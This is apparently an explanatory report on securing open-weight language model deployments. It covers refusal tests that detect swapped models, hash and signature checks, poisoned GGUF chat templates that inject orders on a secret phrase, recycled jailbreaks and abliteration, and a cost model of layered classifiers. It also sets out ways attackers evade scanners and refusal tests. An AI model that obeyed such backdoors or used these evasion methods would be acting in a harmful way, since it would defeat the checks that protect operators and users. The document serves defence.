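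A host decides whether the model it serves has any guardrails. It can filter requests and answers as a closed provider does, and because it holds the weights, it can train a probe on the model's internal activity. It can also encode customers' text so that typed markers can't become special tokens, which takes even less work. The main commercial drawback of guardrails is that some customers will prefer a host that refuses less.

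Hosts also need to know that they are still serving the model they installed. A routine refusal test would probably have exposed the Prime Intellect swap much sooner. For example, a host could send its own service 20 harmful requests an hour and investigate if the model answers four or more. If the genuine model answers 2% of such requests, independently each time, the test would raise a false alarm about once every 70 days. A copy that answers 99% of them would set off the alarm in the first hour.

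The test works best when it looks like normal traffic. An intruder who can redirect requests could recognise a fixed set of test questions and send only those to the original model. The host should vary the wording and send the questions from ordinary accounts. Customers can run the same test, but they should tell the host first because its classifiers may otherwise get their accounts closed.

A host should also test its models against known jailbreaks, since attackers will try them. Running a list of old attacks against DeepSeek-V4-Pro would quickly have shown that it was vulnerable to the recycled jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues used. A model that passes can still fail against new attacks, so a good result mostly shows that the host hasn't neglected the known ones.

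Refusal tests would miss a tampered chat template that acts only on a secret phrase. To catch that, someone has to inspect the files.

### Organisations running their own copy

Before loading a downloaded model, an organisation can check that the file is the one the developer published. One way is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. If the downloaded file's hash matches the published one, the files are the same. But an attacker who takes over the download page could replace both the file and its hash. A digital signature is safer because only the holder of the developer's private key can produce it, and anyone can check it with the public key.

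Checking a file takes little time or money, but many people run compressed versions made by volunteers, and the hashes of those files can't match the developer's original. Fogel and colleagues point out that people share GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they were made. Ordinary software has a standard for such records, SLSA, which lets users trace a program back to its source. Until models have something similar, an organisation can download the developer's original files, verify them and compress them itself, though this takes more storage and some technical skill.

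Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the chat template in a GGUF file with the developer's version, and they recommend running it automatically before deploying a model. A company that edits its own template can avoid repeated false alarms by reviewing the edited version once and checking later copies against it.

Fogel and colleagues also describe a scanner that sites such as Hugging Face could run on every upload. It would look for a template that goes through the messages, checks whether the user has written a particular phrase, and then adds text to the system message. Legitimate templates do each of these things, but rarely all three together with wording that gives the model orders. The researchers say the scanner would have flagged both of the poisoned files in their evaluation. But an attacker who expected the scan could encode the phrase or spread the logic across several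 parts of the template. Comparing a template line by line with a trusted original is more reliable, where one exists.

An organisation should check the hashes of the model files every time it loads the model, as well as at download, because a download check would have missed the Prime Intellect swap, which happened after installation. The check should preferably run on a separate machine, since an intruder with administrative access could make the server report the old hash.

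Smaller organisations may hesitate to add guardrails because of the cost. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested classifiers that run on ordinary processors and pass uncertain cases to a slower stage. The range of scores treated as uncertain needs to be chosen carefully. In the toxic-language test, the threshold between safe and unsafe was a score of 0.15. With a margin of 0.05 on either side, only borderline cases went to the slower stage, and checking a message took 58.6 milliseconds. Widening the margin to 0.15 covered scores from 0 to 0.30, so most messages went to the slower stage and the time rose to 74.5 milliseconds. Both delays are short compared with the time a reasoning model takes to answer.

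Organisations can also control what their logs expose. Traces from an open-weight model are readable, so staff can search them for passwords and personal details and remove them before sharing a log. Automatic searches miss things, so deleting the trace is safer when nobody needs it. Staff can't read encrypted blocks from a closed model, so deletion is the only option for those. Panfilov and colleagues advise against keeping raw API logs in shared folders or code repositories even after someone has cleaned the visible text.

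Deleting traces may leave the organisation unable to find out later why an agent made a mistake. Keeping them for a few weeks, with access limited to a few people, would preserve most of their value for investigations. If a log has become public, the organisation should remove it and also replace every password and key the agent saw, because others may have copied the log.

### One request through a company's defences

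Suppose a company sells a chemistry tutor built on a downloaded open-weight reasoning model. When the service starts, its software checks the weights and chat template against the copies the company approved. A student with a verified account then asks how a certain pesticide poisons insects.

The server encodes the question as ordinary text and puts it into the template. It doesn't let customers write the start of the answer. A small first classifier flags the question because it mentions poison, so a larger classifier checks it and lets it through. The model then produces a reasoning trace that explains how the pesticide affects the nerves but also digresses into how factories make it.

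An output classifier reads both the trace and the answer. The answer covers only what the student asked, so the company sends it with a short summary of the reasoning that leaves out the manufacturing details. The log records the question, the answer and each classifier's decision. The company keeps the full trace in restricted storage and deletes it after two weeks.

Suppose the company receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first classifier flags 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, so the larger classifier checks about 20,900 requests. It blocks 90% of the harmful requests it checks and 1% of the harmless ones. The model refuses 80% of the harmful requests that remain, and the output classifier stops half of the rest.

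| Layer | Harmful requests still getting through | Harmless requests wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 1,000 | 0 |
| Two input classifiers | 190 | 200 |
| The model's own refusals | 38 | 300 |
| Output classifier | 19 | 100 |

If the larger classifier uses a tenth as much computing as an average answer, running it on every request would add 10% to the company's costs, while running it only on flagged requests would add about 0.2%. The input classifiers block only 0.02% of harmless requests, but harmful requests are so rare that about a fifth of the blocked requests are harmless. Customers therefore need a way to appeal.

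The real result would probably be worse than 19, because the layers don't fail independently. A request worded well enough to fool the first classifier may fool the others too. Attackers also try again, and at a success rate of 1.9% per attempt, 100 attempts give about an 85% chance of at least one success. If the company closes each account after five attempts, the chance per account is about 9%, and the attacker needs 20 accounts to make all 100 attempts.

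If a model's weights are public, an attacker can download it instead of opening multiple accounts with the company that serves it. The company's classifiers, account checks, limits on prefilling and token probabilities, and refusal tests run on its own server, so they don't affect the attacker's copy. Abliteration also removes most of the model's own refusals. The company's file checks and log rules are still useful because they protect the company and its customers from other people.

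Educated Guesswork's *ai security policy* calls guardrails "modestly effective for hosted models" but considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can switch to open models. It recommends focusing on the damage misuse does downstream. This view is reasonable for misuse that today's open models already allow, but less convincing for closed models that are much more capable than open ones.

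### Developers who publish weights

A developer can sign its files, publish the original template and offer official compressed versions so that fewer people depend on volunteers. These steps take little effort and protect honest users. To limit misuse, the developer has to act before release, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or holding back a model that proves too dangerous.

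DeepSeek set out rules for the second option on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will approve a model's API service and its weights separately, so a model may pass for one but not the other. It will rate each model on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Each rating depends on how the model compares with others already available.

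| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis against fixed "red lines", measures to reduce risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
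| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the guardrails of its own service, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms. Concordia found that V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often without those guardrails. But switching off guardrails leaves the model's refusal training in place, so a more realistic test would also retrain the model for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

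The tiers are based on marginal risk and share its main weakness. Concordia found V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so the model would probably count as L1 in all of them, however easily attackers got past its safeguards. Each time a competitor releases a stronger open model, DeepSeek can publish more capable models under the easiest rules. The red lines set a fixed limit for L2 and L3, but DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to apply them and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis.

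The committee is also mostly internal. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that it has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek says the teams that evaluate safety will be independent of those that manage releases, but some of the people deciding whether a model is safe to publish may still come from the teams that built it.

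The policy may not be in force. DeepSeek published it on 3 December, but it was gone from the company's website the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The Chinese news site therefore had to describe it from copies that social media users had saved.
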